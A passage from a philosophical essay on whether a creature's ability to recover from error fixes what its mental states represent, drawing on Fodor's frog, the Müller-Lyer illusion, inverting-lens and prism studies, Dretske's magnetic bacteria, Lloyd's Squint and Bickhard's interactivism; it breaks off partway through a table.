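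The invented frog has the same problem. If a second experimenter dusted the flies with the bitter substance and dipped the pellets in meat juice, the frog might well learn to snap at pellets and leave flies alone. It would be using the same capacity to learn as before, yet nobody would say that it had stopped mistaking flies for pellets. Taking the state to mean "edible moving thing" instead of "fly" doesn't solve the problem, because a bitter fly is still food and a tasty pellet isn't. A function-based theorist can say that the first training helped the state do what selection favoured it for, while the second hindered it. That is a good answer, but it relies on the history of frogs, and the argument from recovery was meant to rely on present dispositions.

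### Why ideal conditions are hard to specify

The obvious remedy is to go back to ideal conditions and count only what a system would do in those. Boghossian spells out what this would take. For every thinker S and concept R, there would have to be conditions *O* such that:

if *O* holds, then whenever S judges that something is R, it is R.

*O* has to rule out error completely, and the description of *O* must not mention meaning or the content of anyone's beliefs. Boghossian argues that no conditions can meet both requirements. Someone may take a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, for a magpie because he thinks magpies look like that, or because he thinks all the birds nearby are magpies. He may even think that the Pope is always right and has called this one a magpie. Endlessly many beliefs could cause the mistake, and *O* would have to exclude them all. Apparently it could do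 so only by identifying them by their content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

A frog probably has no beliefs about unrelated matters that could affect how it responds to what it sees, so perhaps we could describe good conditions for it in purely physical terms, such as bright light, short range and a healthy retina. But the frog in the philosophers' example snaps at pellets even in those conditions, so the method gives the content "small dark moving thing". We could get "fly" by choosing a pond with no pellets, but we could equally get "pellet" by choosing a pond with no flies, and we would have a reason to prefer the first pond only if we had already settled on "fly".

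Cummins thinks that theorists who appeal to ideal conditions end up pointing to a case where things went well and saying "conditions like that". In *Covariance II* he compares this to explaining caloric, the heat fluid of early physics, as whatever increases in a pan of tap water on a lighted stove. The description may pick something out without explaining what it is.

Jared Warren (2020) tries to avoid the circle by replacing ideal conditions with normal ones, in which nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with a person's thinking. Roughly, a person means addition if she would nearly always give the sum in such conditions. Berg objects, using Putnam's example of elms and beeches, that a sober, rested person might call both "elm" while agreeing that they are different kinds of tree. Warren's account implies that this person means "elm or beech", and so is never wrong to call a beech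 an "elm". Warren also concedes that some errors may occur in normal conditions. Berg asks what makes them errors if what people do in those conditions sets the standard.

These objections are hard to answer on the constitutive reading of the requirement, but they are much weaker if recovery is only evidence of content. A biologist testing whether a frog's state means "fly" can, without circularity, choose conditions that are good for telling flies from other things, because she is testing a claim about content, not explaining what content is. A theorist could also keep recovery as a necessary condition and use something else, such as the state's function, to determine which changes are corrections. A frog's inability to learn to tell flies from other things could then rule out "fly", but learning alone would not establish that the state means "fly".

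## Perceptual illusions and animals that repeat a mistake

Some mistakes persist after people discover them. In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a drawing of two equal lines, one ending in ordinary arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and found that they match.

Someone who has measured the lines has recovered from the error much as Macbeth did. She no longer believes that one line is longer, but it still looks longer, and her visual system responds to the drawing as it did before. So whether she could recover from this error depends on whether the recovery requirement applies to her or to her visual system.

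### The person or the visual system

If the requirement is that the person can recover from the error, the illusion easily meets it, because she can measure the lines with a ruler. But many animals that can't use rulers seem to see the illusion too. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) describes an experiment in which guppies learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When the researchers then showed them the Müller-Lyer figure, the fish tended to choose the line with the splayed fins. Control tests ruled out a preference for whichever figure took up more space. Other researchers have found similar results in pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys.

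If a visual state can be wrong only in a creature that can discover the error, then the woman's visual system misrepresents the lines and the guppy's does not, even if the fins affect both in the same way. It would be strange for the content of such a basic visual state to depend on whether the creature can measure the lines.

If the requirement applies to the visual system instead, the illusion does not seem to meet it, so vision would not misrepresent the lines. The visual state that normally goes with a longer line would have a less specific content, such as "longer or with splayed fins", which is true of the drawing.

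But that conclusion is premature. The lines look equal when the fins are erased, so the visual system responds to length alone in many circumstances. These easy cases can fix what the state is about, as the coin in the palm did for the man who dropped one overboard, and the fins then make the state wrong. The recovery requirement is only for correct use "in the same kind of case", and comparing two lines is arguably the same kind of case with or without fins. The frog in the philosophers' story has no such easy cases.

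The most promising reason to treat the plain lines as the standard, rather than the finned ones, is that animals use perceived length to reach, jump and squeeze through gaps, and only actual length matters for those tasks. But this reason depends on what the perceptual state is for, so it relies on something like a function-based account.

Some philosophers deny that vision represents the lines at all. Naive realists hold that a conscious visual experience is partly made up of the objects someone sees and their actual properties, which leaves no visual content to be inaccurate. Phillips (2016), in *Naïve Realism and the Science of (Some) Illusions*, explains how they can still make sense of illusions. On this view, a straight stick in water looks bent because its actual look strikes people as similar to that of bent things, and any mistake lies in that response. Bill Brewer treats the Müller-Lyer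 lines in the same way, comparing the drawing to a pair of unequal lines at different distances. Phillips thinks the evidence is against Brewer's comparison. For example, in a related illusion, fins make two lines look out of alignment, which differences in distance do not obviously explain. But Phillips defends the general approach against philosophers such as Michael Tye, who think the simplest explanation of an illusion is that the experience has inaccurate content.

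Naive realism doesn't solve the problem. After measuring the lines, the woman is still inclined to find them unequal, though she no longer trusts the inclination. Whether we call what remains a visual content or an inclination, a defender of the requirement must decide whether it can be mistaken when nothing she learns will change it.

The visual system may also represent the same distance in more than one way. Castillo Rodriguez, DeNavas and colleagues (2026), in *Differences in perceived separation in the Müller-Lyer Illusion are non-functional*, tested whether making a gap look wider changes how fast things seem to move across it, and found that it doesn't. If vision used one estimate of the gap for every purpose, an object that crossed the wider-looking gap in the same time should look faster. So one part of the visual system may get the distance right while another gets it wrong, and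 it may be too crude to ask whether the visual system as a whole can recover from error.

### Why the ruler does not help

Fodor explained why illusions persist by treating vision as a *module*, a specialised system with access to very little of what the perceiver believes. He called this isolation *informational encapsulation*. Edward (2011), in *Theory-Laden Experience and Illusions*, quotes Fodor's 1984 conclusion that a thing's appearance can be "peculiarly unaffected" by what the observer knows about it.

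Fodor (1988), in *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, suggests that vision relies on background information about how solid objects project flat images onto the retina. It cannot use whatever the viewer happens to have learned about rulers or physics. The philosopher Paul Churchland had objected that people can learn to flip an ambiguous drawing, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, by changing their assumptions about it. Fodor replied that they do it by changing where they look. He compared them to someone who boasts of being able to choose his heart rate, but raises it by touching his toes a hundred times and lowers it by taking a nap.

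The same reasoning applies to someone who covers the fins with her thumbs. The lines now look equal because she has changed what reaches her eyes. Her visual system still responds to fins in the same way, so the illusion returns when she lifts her thumbs.

Edward doubts that the persistence of the illusion shows as much as Fodor thought. Someone who knows the drawing may see it *as* a Müller-Lyer figure, a type of drawing in which the lines are equal, while the fins still make the lines look unequal. Her knowledge would then have changed her experience without removing the illusion. Edward admits that he has no test to distinguish this from a case in which she has the same experience and thinks differently about it. Even if he is right, her recovery would be very partial, because the lines would still look unequal to her.

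Fodor's view of vision is hard to reconcile with his remark about the frog. On his view, nothing a person learns by measuring lines with a ruler reaches her visual system, much as nothing the frog swallows changes its response to pellets. If that is why the frog's state is not mistaken, her visual state seems not to be mistaken either. Fodor could reply that he was talking about people, and that he and Macbeth recover whatever their visual systems do. But then the illusion would be a mistake only until she measured the lines, and most people would say that the lines still look different from how they are after she measures them. The better reply is that her visual system gets plain lines right, whereas the frog never gets pellets right. That reply makes misrepresentation depend on whether a system has easy cases, not on whether it can correct the hard ones.

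### Can an illusion wear off?

Practice weakens the illusion a lot, but knowing about it has little effect. Dewar (1967), in *Effect of length of oblique lines and prominence of the horizontal line*, had people judge the figure 500 times. The illusion shrank, and came close to zero in a version where the horizontal line stood out more than the fins. It did not disappear, although earlier investigators had reported that it would.

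Coren and Porac (1984), in *Structural and cognitive components in the Müller-Lyer illusion assessed via Cyclopean presentation*, tried to separate the part of the illusion that people can unlearn from the part they can't. They divided 40 students into four groups of ten and had them adjust one part of the figure until it looked as long as the other. Three groups could see the figure as a whole, and at first they erred by about 40% of the length. The fourth group looked with one eye at a figure buried among dozens of similar angles, which obscured the overall pattern, and they erred by only 19%. Everyone then spent five minutes moving their eyes from corner to corner. The error in the first three groups fell by about half, to roughly the level of the fourth group, whose error barely changed. Coren and Porac concluded that a little under half of the illusion comes from the optics and wiring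 of the visual system, and the rest from habits of processing that practice can change.

Eye movements may explain how practice helps. The eyes tend to overshoot the ends of the line that looks too long and stop short of the ends of the line that looks too short, and each miss requires a small correction. Coren and Porac suggest that these misses provide information about the illusion, which would explain why earlier experimenters found much less improvement when people could not move their eyes across the figure. Outside feedback also helps. In *Nonequivalent roles for motor and visual feedback*, Brosvic, Farrelly and colleagues found that visual feedback alone reduced the illusion by 38%. None of this contradicts Fodor, because a person can be certain that the lines are equal without her eyes having made any of the misses that seem to reduce the illusion.

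It is less clear that people who improve with practice have corrected their perception of length. Dewar (1965), in *Stimulus Determinants of the Müller-Lyer Illusion and its Decrement*, thought that they might just learn to attend to the line and not the fins. In one of his experiments, some people practised on a figure with sharply angled fins (60 degrees) and others on one with wide fins (120 degrees). When both groups then judged the wide figure, those who had practised on the sharp one showed the smaller illusion. That is odd if practice corrects the perceived length of a particular figure, but makes sense if people learned to ignore fins by practising with the sharper ones. Learning what to ignore still improves how the visual system uses its input, but it is more like covering the fins than discovering how they affect perceived length.

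Years of looking carefully at pictures seem to make people slightly less susceptible to visual illusions. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists, trainees and radiographers with 107 students. The experts did no better than the students on Müller-Lyer figures when the lines differed by 20% or less, but when the difference was larger, they picked the longer line 96% of the time and the students 87%. Experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer, so it isn't certain that their training made the difference.

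Experience in childhood may matter more. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, draw on a study that Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits published in 1966. It covered 17 groups around the world and measured how much longer the line with arrowheads had to be before people saw the two lines as equal. The results varied widely:

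| Group | People | Extra length needed |
|---|---|---|
| Children in Evanston, Illinois | 77 | over 20% |
| Adults in Evanston | 111 | 19% |
| Bete children, Ivory Coast | 37 | 3% |
| San adults, Kalahari | 36 | 1% |
| Suku children, Congo | 21 | 0% |

Segall and his colleagues suggested that people who grow up among right-angled buildings come to see such fins as the corners of rooms and boxes. McCauley and Henrich do not insist on that explanation, but they think something in the first twenty years of life explains the difference. They concede that the data do not show that adults' visual systems can change in this way, and that nobody has shown that learning about the illusion makes it fade immediately.

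Amir and Firestone think the data are much weaker than they look. Some fieldworkers relied on interpreters and were not sure what the participants had understood, and one admitted to an impulse to ask people to reconsider unexpected answers. Segall's team also left out people whose answers seemed confused, sometimes more than half of a group. Amir and Firestone list 100 Zulu participants, while McCauley and Henrich's figures cover only 35. With everyone included, the Zulu results would have been closer to those of the Western groups.

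The most striking evidence that Amir and Firestone cite comes from nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, who were born with dense cataracts. Soon after surgery, all of them saw the illusion in every version of the figure, so it probably doesn't depend on growing up among buildings. However, the children only had to pick the longer line, so the experiment didn't measure how strong the illusion was, and experience could still strengthen or weaken it. The dispute continues. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports large differences on several other illusions between people in Britain and the United States and people in rural Namibia.

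The cross-cultural data are less relevant to the recovery requirement than the practice studies. If a San adult sees the lines as equal, she hasn't recovered from an error, because she was never wrong about them. At most, the data show that a woman from Evanston would have seen the lines correctly if she had grown up somewhere else. It's doubtful that this fact about her childhood gives her the ability to recover at forty. In the practice studies, the same person's perception improves, though in Coren and Porac's experiment it went only about halfway.

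### Inverting lenses, prisms and rotated eyes

Illusions such as Müller-Lyer's are small and rarely do any harm. Psychologists have also studied much larger errors by changing what reaches the eye. In the 1890s George Stratton covered one eye and wore lenses over the other that turned the scene upside down and swapped left and right. In his longer experiment, he wore the lenses for 87 hours over eight days. At first he kept reaching the wrong way. By the end he could move around the house without much trouble, and he reported that the scene sometimes seemed upright.

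In the following century Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler, in Innsbruck, had people wear inverting or reversing goggles for days or weeks. Some learned to ride a bicycle while wearing them. Kohler reported that things also gradually came to look upright, especially when the wearer touched them. McCauley and Henrich similarly describe people who wear inverting lenses as seeing the world more or less normally after a couple of weeks. But in *The Myth of Upright Vision* (1999), David Linden and colleagues tested four people who wore such goggles for six to ten days, and found that they became skilful but still saw the world upside down.

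Fodor's explanation of these experiments fits Linden's result well. As an animal grows, the distances between its eyes and limbs change, so it has to keep adjusting how it reaches for what it sees. Fodor suggests that someone wearing inverting lenses uses the same ability in an extreme form and learns to "grasp down for what looks up". He cites a 1961 study by Richard Held and Joseph Bossom, in which people who moved around by themselves adapted to distorting lenses much more than those whom the experimenters wheeled around. If Fodor is right, the recovery is mostly in the link between seeing and reaching. A wearer riding her bicycle is then like someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines, since she gets things right even though they still look wrong. If Kohler is right, things can come to look right again, even though the lenses produce a far larger error than the fins do.

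Some animals do much worse. In 1956 the psychologist Eckhard Hess described chicks that had worn prisms since hatching, which shifted everything they saw about seven degrees to one side. He let them peck at a brass nail set in soft clay, so that every peck left a mark. On the first day the marks were widely scattered around a point beside the nail. A few days later they were tightly clustered, like those of chicks without displacing prisms, but they were still beside the nail.

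Hess concluded that chicks cannot learn where things are from their own misses, which may have been too strong. In 1968 P. J. Rossi reported in *Science* that newly hatched chicks adapt to prisms of this kind and miss in the opposite direction when the prisms come off. People show the same aftereffect, usually after a few minutes of reaching with prisms on.

Nobody has found much flexibility in the newts and frogs that Roger Sperry studied in the 1940s. He rotated their eyes 180 degrees in the sockets and let them heal. When he held a lure above and behind one of the animals, it struck downwards and forwards. The animals kept striking in the wrong direction for months without improving, even though they missed every time.

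Such a frog seems to see the fly in the wrong place. If it does, that counts against the recovery requirement, because the frog will never see the fly in the right place. A defender of the requirement could reply that the state correctly means "fly above" and that the frog's muscles respond to it in the wrong way. The frog's present dispositions do not determine whether the state means "fly above" or "fly below", because it now occurs when a fly is above the frog but makes the frog strike below. A function-based theorist can argue from history that the rotated frog is misplacing the fly, because in its ancestors this state guided strikes towards flies that really were below.

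A defender of the requirement can also accept that the frog misplaces the fly. Before the operation, it located flies accurately and used the same states correctly in each section of its visual field. It is like the woman who has a stroke after mistaking a cow for a horse, and anyone who counts the abilities she had before the stroke can count the frog's earlier abilities too. Hess's chicks had no such past, since they wore prisms from the start. But a chick could presumably peck accurately if its prisms were removed, which would change its view without changing the chick itself. So even the strictest version of the requirement allows that the chick is mistaken about where the nail is.

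These animals show that a creature can make the same error all its life and still meet the requirement, provided that it gets easier cases right or once did. The frog in the philosophers' example never gets them right, but real frogs may.

### What frogs and toads learn to refuse

Frogs and toads are choosier about moving things than the philosophers' story suggests. In a long series of experiments, the neuroscientist Jörg-Peter Ewert showed common toads small dark strips of card. A toad will hunt a strip that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignores the same strip when it moves sideways. So a toad's prey state depends on the combination of shape and movement, not just on size and darkness. It still doesn't distinguish prey from a good imitation, since the toad hunts a strip of card that is as inedible as a pellet.

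If an experimenter keeps moving the same strip of card past a toad that can't catch it, the toad turns towards it less and less often, though dummy prey of a different shape can revive its interest. This decline in response to something repeated is called *habituation*. It is weak evidence of recovery from error, because the toad might lose interest in a dummy that it still represents as prey, just as people stop noticing a ticking clock that they could still hear.

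Experiments with stinging insects are more informative. In 1960 Jane and Lincoln Brower and Peter Westcott reported that toads tended to refuse bumblebees on sight after snapping up a live one and being stung. These toads also refused a harmless robber fly that looks like a bumblebee, though toads that had never been stung would eat it.

Frogs can learn something similar from a single encounter. *Bombardiers and assassins* describes an experiment with an assassin bug, which defends itself by stabbing, and a bombardier beetle, which sprays a hot chemical. Of 20 frogs that met a beetle first, 15 attacked it. Of 23 frogs that met a bug first, 21 attacked it, but only 5 later attacked a beetle. The effect was weaker in the opposite order, as 8 of the 20 frogs that had already met a beetle attacked a bug.

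Five of the frogs had swallowed the bug and may have ignored the beetle because they were full. But another 16 had spat out the bug or broken off the attack as soon as their tongues touched it, and 11 of those also ignored the beetle. These 11 had eaten nothing, so the bad experience probably changed how they responded to the sight of a similar insect.

So frogs can reject things after catching them, and can use the experience to avoid similar things later. That casts doubt on Fodor's claim that frogs would go for pellets forever, but doesn't refute it. Pellets don't sting, and a tasteless pellet might give a frog little reason to behave differently next time. Lettvin and colleagues reported that small moving objects easily fool a frog, but not that a frog never learns. A frog plausibly can't distinguish a pellet from a fly by eye the first time one goes past. An experimenter could quickly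 test whether the same frog would still snap at pellets after a hundred of them, but the philosophical argument has mostly gone ahead without that result.

Fodor's argument doesn't depend on whether real frogs can learn to refuse pellets. It concerns any system that would treat two kinds of thing alike in every circumstance open to it, and an imaginary frog illustrates this as well as a real one. If real frogs can learn to refuse pellets, they satisfy the recovery requirement, and Fodor was wrong to contrast them with himself and Macbeth. He would need another example, perhaps the thermostat that can't tell a warm room from a candle. The thermostat would be a less useful example, because few people thought that a thermostat makes mistakes about candles, whereas many think that a frog makes mistakes about pellets.

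Learning to refuse an insect does not show that a state has an ambitious content, either. The stung toads refused robber flies as well as bumblebees, so they had apparently learned to avoid anything that looked like a bumblebee. A toad's new state is wrong about the robber fly if it means "bumblebee", but right if it means "bumblebee-looking thing". The disjunction problem therefore arises again, even for a state that the toad acquired by learning from what may have been mistakes.

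A frog that lets go of an assassin bug when its tongue touches it has a second source of information, as a person with a ruler does. But the person takes the ruler to be measuring the same thing that looked longer, so the measurement conflicts with the appearance. The frog might respond one way to small moving things and another way to things that hurt, without being able to treat the pain as evidence that it saw the insect wrongly.

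## Recovery by a second route to the same thing

A frog can use what it feels with its tongue to correct what it saw only if touch and sight are two ways of finding out about the same thing. Dretske built an account of error on this idea in his 1986 essay "Misrepresentation", to explain how a purely physical system could get something wrong when nobody is there to interpret it.

A fuel gauge can be wrong, unlike the measles spots in Grice's example. If the needle sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, the gauge is wrong, because its function is to show how much fuel there is, and it normally points to "full" when the tank is full. Dretske called this *functional meaning*. But people gave the gauge its function, so it can't explain how error arises without them. As Feser (2010) explains, Dretske therefore looked for natural functions, which most plausibly come from an organism's biological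 needs.

### A magnet that leads the wrong way

Dretske's test case was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. They line the bacterium up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards in the northern hemisphere. Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* describes how swimming along the field lines takes such bacteria towards the mud. Oxygen kills them, and there is little of it there. Southern bacteria have their magnets the other way round and also swim down.

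It is easy to send them the wrong way. When an observer turns a nearby magnet, the bacteria swim in the new direction, according to Exploratorium's *Magnetic Bacteria*. Someone with a bar magnet can therefore lead them up into water that kills them. Whether the bacterium's own magnets are then in error depends on what their function is to indicate:

| What the magnets have the function of indicating | Northern bacterium beside a misleading bar magnet |
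|---|---|
| the direction of the local magnetic field | correct |
| the direction of the earth's magnetic field | error |
| the way down | error |
| the way to water without oxygen | error |

Dretske could not rule out the reading in the top row. Slater (1990) reports in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske called it the most "modest" reading and found it far-fetched that such a simple mechanism would have the function of indicating where oxygen is. And in one sense the magnets are working perfectly well while they lead the bacterium to its death.

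Slater thinks Dretske's own theory gave him a reason to reject the top row. If the local field had not usually lined up with the way to safe water, bacteria would probably never have evolved magnets that steer them. Dretske answers by distinguishing what a mechanism achieves from how it achieves it. Fruit flies need humid places, and their light receptors help them find these places because dark places tend to be humid. But the receptors do this by indicating how bright a place is, and nothing in the fly need have the function of indicating humidity.

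Others read the case differently. DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, give Millikan's view that the magnets direct the bacterium away from oxygen, not towards north. Bielecka (2014), in *Błędne reprezentacje a pojęcie funkcji w teleosemantyce*, complains that Dretske never settles whether the function belongs to the magnet, to its action, or to its action in so far as that serves the bacterium's needs. If the last is right, a northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere does misrepresent where the safe water is. Everyone in this dispute agrees about what the magnets do and why they evolved, so more biology on those points is unlikely to settle it.

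Dretske concluded that such simple organisms have no clear capacity to misrepresent. The bacterium in his example has only one way of finding safe water, and nothing else in it could put the magnets right. (Many real magnetic bacteria can also sense oxygen directly and adjust their course, but the philosophical example leaves this out.)

### From one cue to a growing list

Dretske's remedy was to look at creatures with more than one route to the same thing. Suppose that a rabbit has an alarm state that sends it down its burrow, and that stoats are what it needs to avoid. "Stoat" would be a *distal* content, about a thing out in the world. "Stoat-shaped outline" would be a *proximal* content, about a cue closer to the rabbit's senses. The argument then goes as follows:

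1. If only the outline sets off the alarm, the state could just as well mean "outline" as "stoat". The rabbit is in the same position as the bacterium.
2. If the scent of a stoat also sets it off, the state is harder to read as being about the outline, because it often occurs when there is no outline to see. What the two cues have in common is the stoat. But the state could still mean "outline or scent".
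3. If the rabbit can learn, the list of cues can change. Jays screech at stoats, and after hearing this a few times the rabbit bolts at the screech alone. Later it may learn other cues.
4. No cue, and no list of cues, is then what the state indicates throughout the rabbit's life. Dretske held that a state can have the function of indicating something only if it indicates that thing through time, so only "stoat" is left.

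If a jay now screeches at a cat, the rabbit's alarm is false. It still means "stoat" because, according to Dretske, it could mean nothing else.

The rabbit meets a version of the recovery requirement that the bacterium does not. A stuffed stoat in a garden has the right outline but smells of sawdust, so a rabbit that came across it in the dark would not be alarmed. A rabbit can't see a real stoat behind a wall, but it may smell it. The rabbit could therefore get right by one route what it gets wrong by another, without a biologist having to flash a light.

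However, this is a fairly weak kind of recovery. In Dretske's scheme, any one of the cues can set off the alarm by itself, so the missing scent doesn't calm a rabbit that has already seen the stuffed stoat. The rabbit can keep making the same mistake by day for the rest of its life, even if it is right about the stuffed stoat at night.

### Is an open-ended list still a list?

One objection is that the rabbit has a definite list of cues at any given moment. If today's list is "outline or scent or screech", and that is what the state means today, the rabbit is not mistaken about today's stuffed stoat. When the rabbit learns another cue, the state comes to mean a longer disjunction. Dretske admitted that there is a definite list at each stage, but he denied that the state has the function of indicating it, because the list will not last.

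That reply looks weak by itself, since it isn't obvious why a function must last. A better reply is that the outlines, scents and screeches on the list have little in common apart from their connection with stoats. The rabbit learned the screech because jays screech when stoats are about. "Stoat" therefore explains how the list grew and roughly what will join it next, while the disjunction only covers what is on it so far. This reply also appeals to the rabbit's present disposition to learn new signs of stoats, so it might satisfy someone like Fodor who wants present dispositions to fix content.

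But the original cues, the outline and the scent, might also explain the list. In this kind of learning, an animal comes to respond to a new stimulus because it has occurred together with one that already produced the response. The rabbit learned the screech because it came with the outline or the scent, and it would have learned the same thing from a stuffed stoat that came with the screech. So perhaps the state has always meant "outline or scent", and the screech is just a sign of those. This explanation fails only if the rabbit can keep learning without the original cues. Few rabbits lose both sight and smell and go on learning new cues from the screech, but in one that did, only stoats could explain what all the cues have in common.

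Lecture notes from the University of Houston raise a related problem for theories that rely on a learning history. If a state's content depends on what the state covaries with, it depends on what would set the state off, whether or not it did so while the animal was learning. A stuffed stoat would have set off the alarm at any time in the rabbit's life, so it arguably belonged in the content from the start.

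Slater finds two further faults in the appeal to learning. One is an ambiguity in Dretske's claim that the meaning of the cues is not "time-invariant". He could mean that the list of cues *can* change or that it *has* changed.

A rabbit that has spent its life in a hutch, where only the outline has ever set off its alarm, could learn other cues but never has. If it is enough that the list of cues can change, this rabbit's state cannot mean "outline". But it is hard to see why unused possibilities should stop the state from having the function of indicating an outline now. Dretske himself let local accidents fix what a sign means. A ringing doorbell means that someone is at the door partly because squirrels don't happen to ring doorbells, although they could. If instead the list must actually have changed, the capacity to learn doesn't make the hutch rabbit capable of error, because it would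 first have to learn a new cue.

A recovery requirement concerns what a creature could do, so its defenders must hold that being able to learn is enough, even if the creature has not yet used that ability. But Slater's example shows that Dretske's argument works best for animals that have already learned.

Her other criticism is that animals learn false signs and miss good ones. Dretske described learning as a process in which a state comes to respond to genuine signs of the thing it indicates. If that is true by definition, the rabbit's state still means "stoat" however many cues the rabbit adds. But the description then fits only what Slater calls the Perfect Learner, which never picks up a false sign. Real animals come to dislike harmless foods because the taste was unfamiliar, attack whatever is nearby after something hurts them, and go on avoiding things long after the danger has passed.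 As an example of a missed sign, Slater cites experiments by the psychologist Robert Rescorla in which a shock followed every tone. Rats that also received shocks without the tone did not learn to fear it, although it was a perfectly reliable warning.

A real rabbit might learn to bolt at the creak of a gate because a stoat once appeared as the gate swung. If enough of its cues were like that, its alarm would no longer indicate stoats. Dretske could say that the rabbit reasonably learned this cue from its experience, but if "experience" means how things seemed to the rabbit, he is relying on the notion of representation he set out to explain.

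This objection is serious but probably not fatal. Dretske needs most, but not all, of the rabbit's cues to be good signs, and it is hard to say how many are enough. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to ring doorbells, and asks when a ring would stop being a sign of a visitor. Her answer is that it depends on how much one wants visitors, but Dretske's theory can't appeal to anyone's wants. A function-based theorist could reply that natural selection sets the standard, since it favoured learning because learning usually helped rabbits avoid predators. But then the ancestors' history explains much of what Dretske used learning to explain. He gave learning a different role in his 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, though Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that the book also fails to explain representation in terms of correlation and function.

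### Two sensors and no learning

The theory in Dan Lloyd's *Simple Minds* (1989) also involves several routes, but not learning. Aizawa (1994), in *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation*, explains the theory with Lloyd's example of Squint, an imaginary creature that needs to move towards light. Squint has two light sensors that point in slightly different directions, so their fields of view overlap in a small region in front of it. A central state occurs only when both sensors fire, and it makes Squint move forward.

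Lloyd gives three conditions that together are enough for representation. The state must depend on at least two signals occurring together. Some single events must be able to set off all of those signals, and the state represents whichever of these events is most probable given that the state has occurred. The state must also be able to cause behaviour or another representation. For Squint, the most probable single event is a light in the region where the two fields cross.

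The second sensor makes false alarms rarer. If each sensor fires by accident one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both do so together only one time in 10,000. But errors are still possible. Two lamps beyond the crossing region, one in each sensor's field, will trigger the state even though there is no light in the region itself, so Squint moves forward and is wrong.

Lloyd needs a separate rule to exclude the disjunction "a light in the region or two lamps beyond it". The two sensors can't exclude it, because it is true whenever "a light in the region" is true and so can't be less probable. Lloyd's rule is that only natural events can be represented, and two unrelated lamps don't make up one natural event. The rule could also be applied to a creature with one sensor. It would not help with the frog, since a small dark thing moving past is as natural an event as a fly moving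 past. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche (2018) look for a better reason in evolution, and identify circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form beliefs about X and not about "X or Y".

Aizawa argues that Lloyd's theory still doesn't make the state represent something distal. Light passing from the crossing region to both sensors is also a single event, and he thinks it is more probable than a light in the region. For example, suppose that of 1,000 occurrences of Squint's state, a light in the region causes 960, a pair of lamps beyond it causes 30, and the sensors misfire together in the other 10. Light from the distant lamps crosses the region on its way to the sensors, so light passes from the region to the sensors in 99% of cases, while there is a light in the region in only 96%. By Lloyd's rule,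 the state then represents the passing light, and Squint makes no error when the distant lamps cause it.

The rule also seems to have the odd result that a state set off by birds represents physical objects, because a physical object is always at least as probable as a bird. If the rule instead picked whatever sets off the state most readily, and that was a large male cardinal two feet away, then a creature that caught and ate a female cardinal would have made a mistake, even if it got a good meal.

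Aizawa also doubts that the number of routes matters. A person who is deaf in one ear can still follow a trumpet solo. Lloyd could count the many nerve fibres in her good ear as separate routes, but they converge on the vibration of the eardrum, so she would be hearing her eardrum and not the trumpet. Few people would say that a falling domino represents anything, yet a row of dominoes can meet all three conditions if one of them falls only when two others hit it together and the last one starts a motor.

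His most useful case for the question of recovery is a version of Squint whose two sensors cover exactly the same area, so anything outside that fools one will fool the other. A second route helps only if different things fool it, as with the rabbit's eyes and nose. Even then, a longer disjunction remains, because something could look, smell and sound like a stoat without being one. Extra routes make such decoys rarer, and so make the modest reading of the state more cumbersome, but they don't rule that reading out.

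Squint has one advantage over the rabbit. Its state needs both signals, so one sensor's false alarm has no effect if the other sensor doesn't fire. Frogs that spat out assassin bugs suggest that frogs may have a similar check at the mouth. If swallowing requires both the right look and the right feel, the frog in the philosophers' story also has a second route, and the pellet it swallows must fool both its eyes and its tongue.

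## Recovery as detecting one's own failure

An observer can call a frog's snap at an assassin bug an error, but the frog's spitting the bug out doesn't show that the snap was an error for the frog. In *Interaction and Representation*, Bickhard argues that the difference between error for an observer and error for the system itself is crucial. He thinks a theory of representation must explain how a system could detect its own errors, and he calls such errors *system-detectable*. This is a stronger requirement than the usual one, that a representation could be wrong. But it does not require a creature to catch every mistake, since Bickhard (2009), in *The interactivist model*, allows that detection may be fallible and occasional.

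In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard objects that other theories describe errors only an observer could notice. In Morse code, for example, three dots stand for "S" only for people who already know the letter and the code. A scientist who finds that activity in a frog's retina varies with the light can treat the activity as a code for the light, but the frog knows nothing about this correspondence. The frog also cannot consult its evolutionary history to find out that its fly-detecting state is not for detecting pebbles.

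Millikan can answer that the frog's history could make its state false even if the frog never finds out. Similarly, a forged banknote is a forgery because of who printed it, even if nobody who handles it can tell. Bickhard would reply that such a state is false only for the observer. He is at least right that an error the frog can't register can't affect what it does next.

### When an interaction fails

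Bickhard's own theory starts from the need to choose. A frog that sees a fly can flick out its tongue and eat, but if it also sees a hawk's shadow, it can jump into the water. To choose between these, it needs something inside it that indicates which interactions are possible and how each would turn out. If the frog had to represent the outcome as an event in the world, the theory would be explaining representation by representation. Bickhard therefore takes the outcomes to be internal states of the frog. His account then works as follows:

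1. The neural activity that flies usually cause sets up an indication that flicking the tongue is possible and will lead to a certain internal state.
2. This will happen only if the surroundings cooperate, for example if there is something to catch. The indication presupposes such conditions without representing them explicitly.
3. The frog flicks its tongue.
4. If it does not enter the indicated state, at least one of the presuppositions was false.
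5. The failure is a fact about the frog's internal states, so it can affect what the frog does next.

According to Bickhard, the frog represents the possibility of "tongue-flicking-and-eating", not flies. He calls the disjunction problem a red herring that arises only if we think of representation as a correspondence between states and things. But we can still ask whether the frog is wrong about the pellet, and the answer depends on which internal state it was prepared for:

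| Indicated outcome | Fly caught | Pellet swallowed | Fly escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| something touches the tongue | holds | holds | fails |
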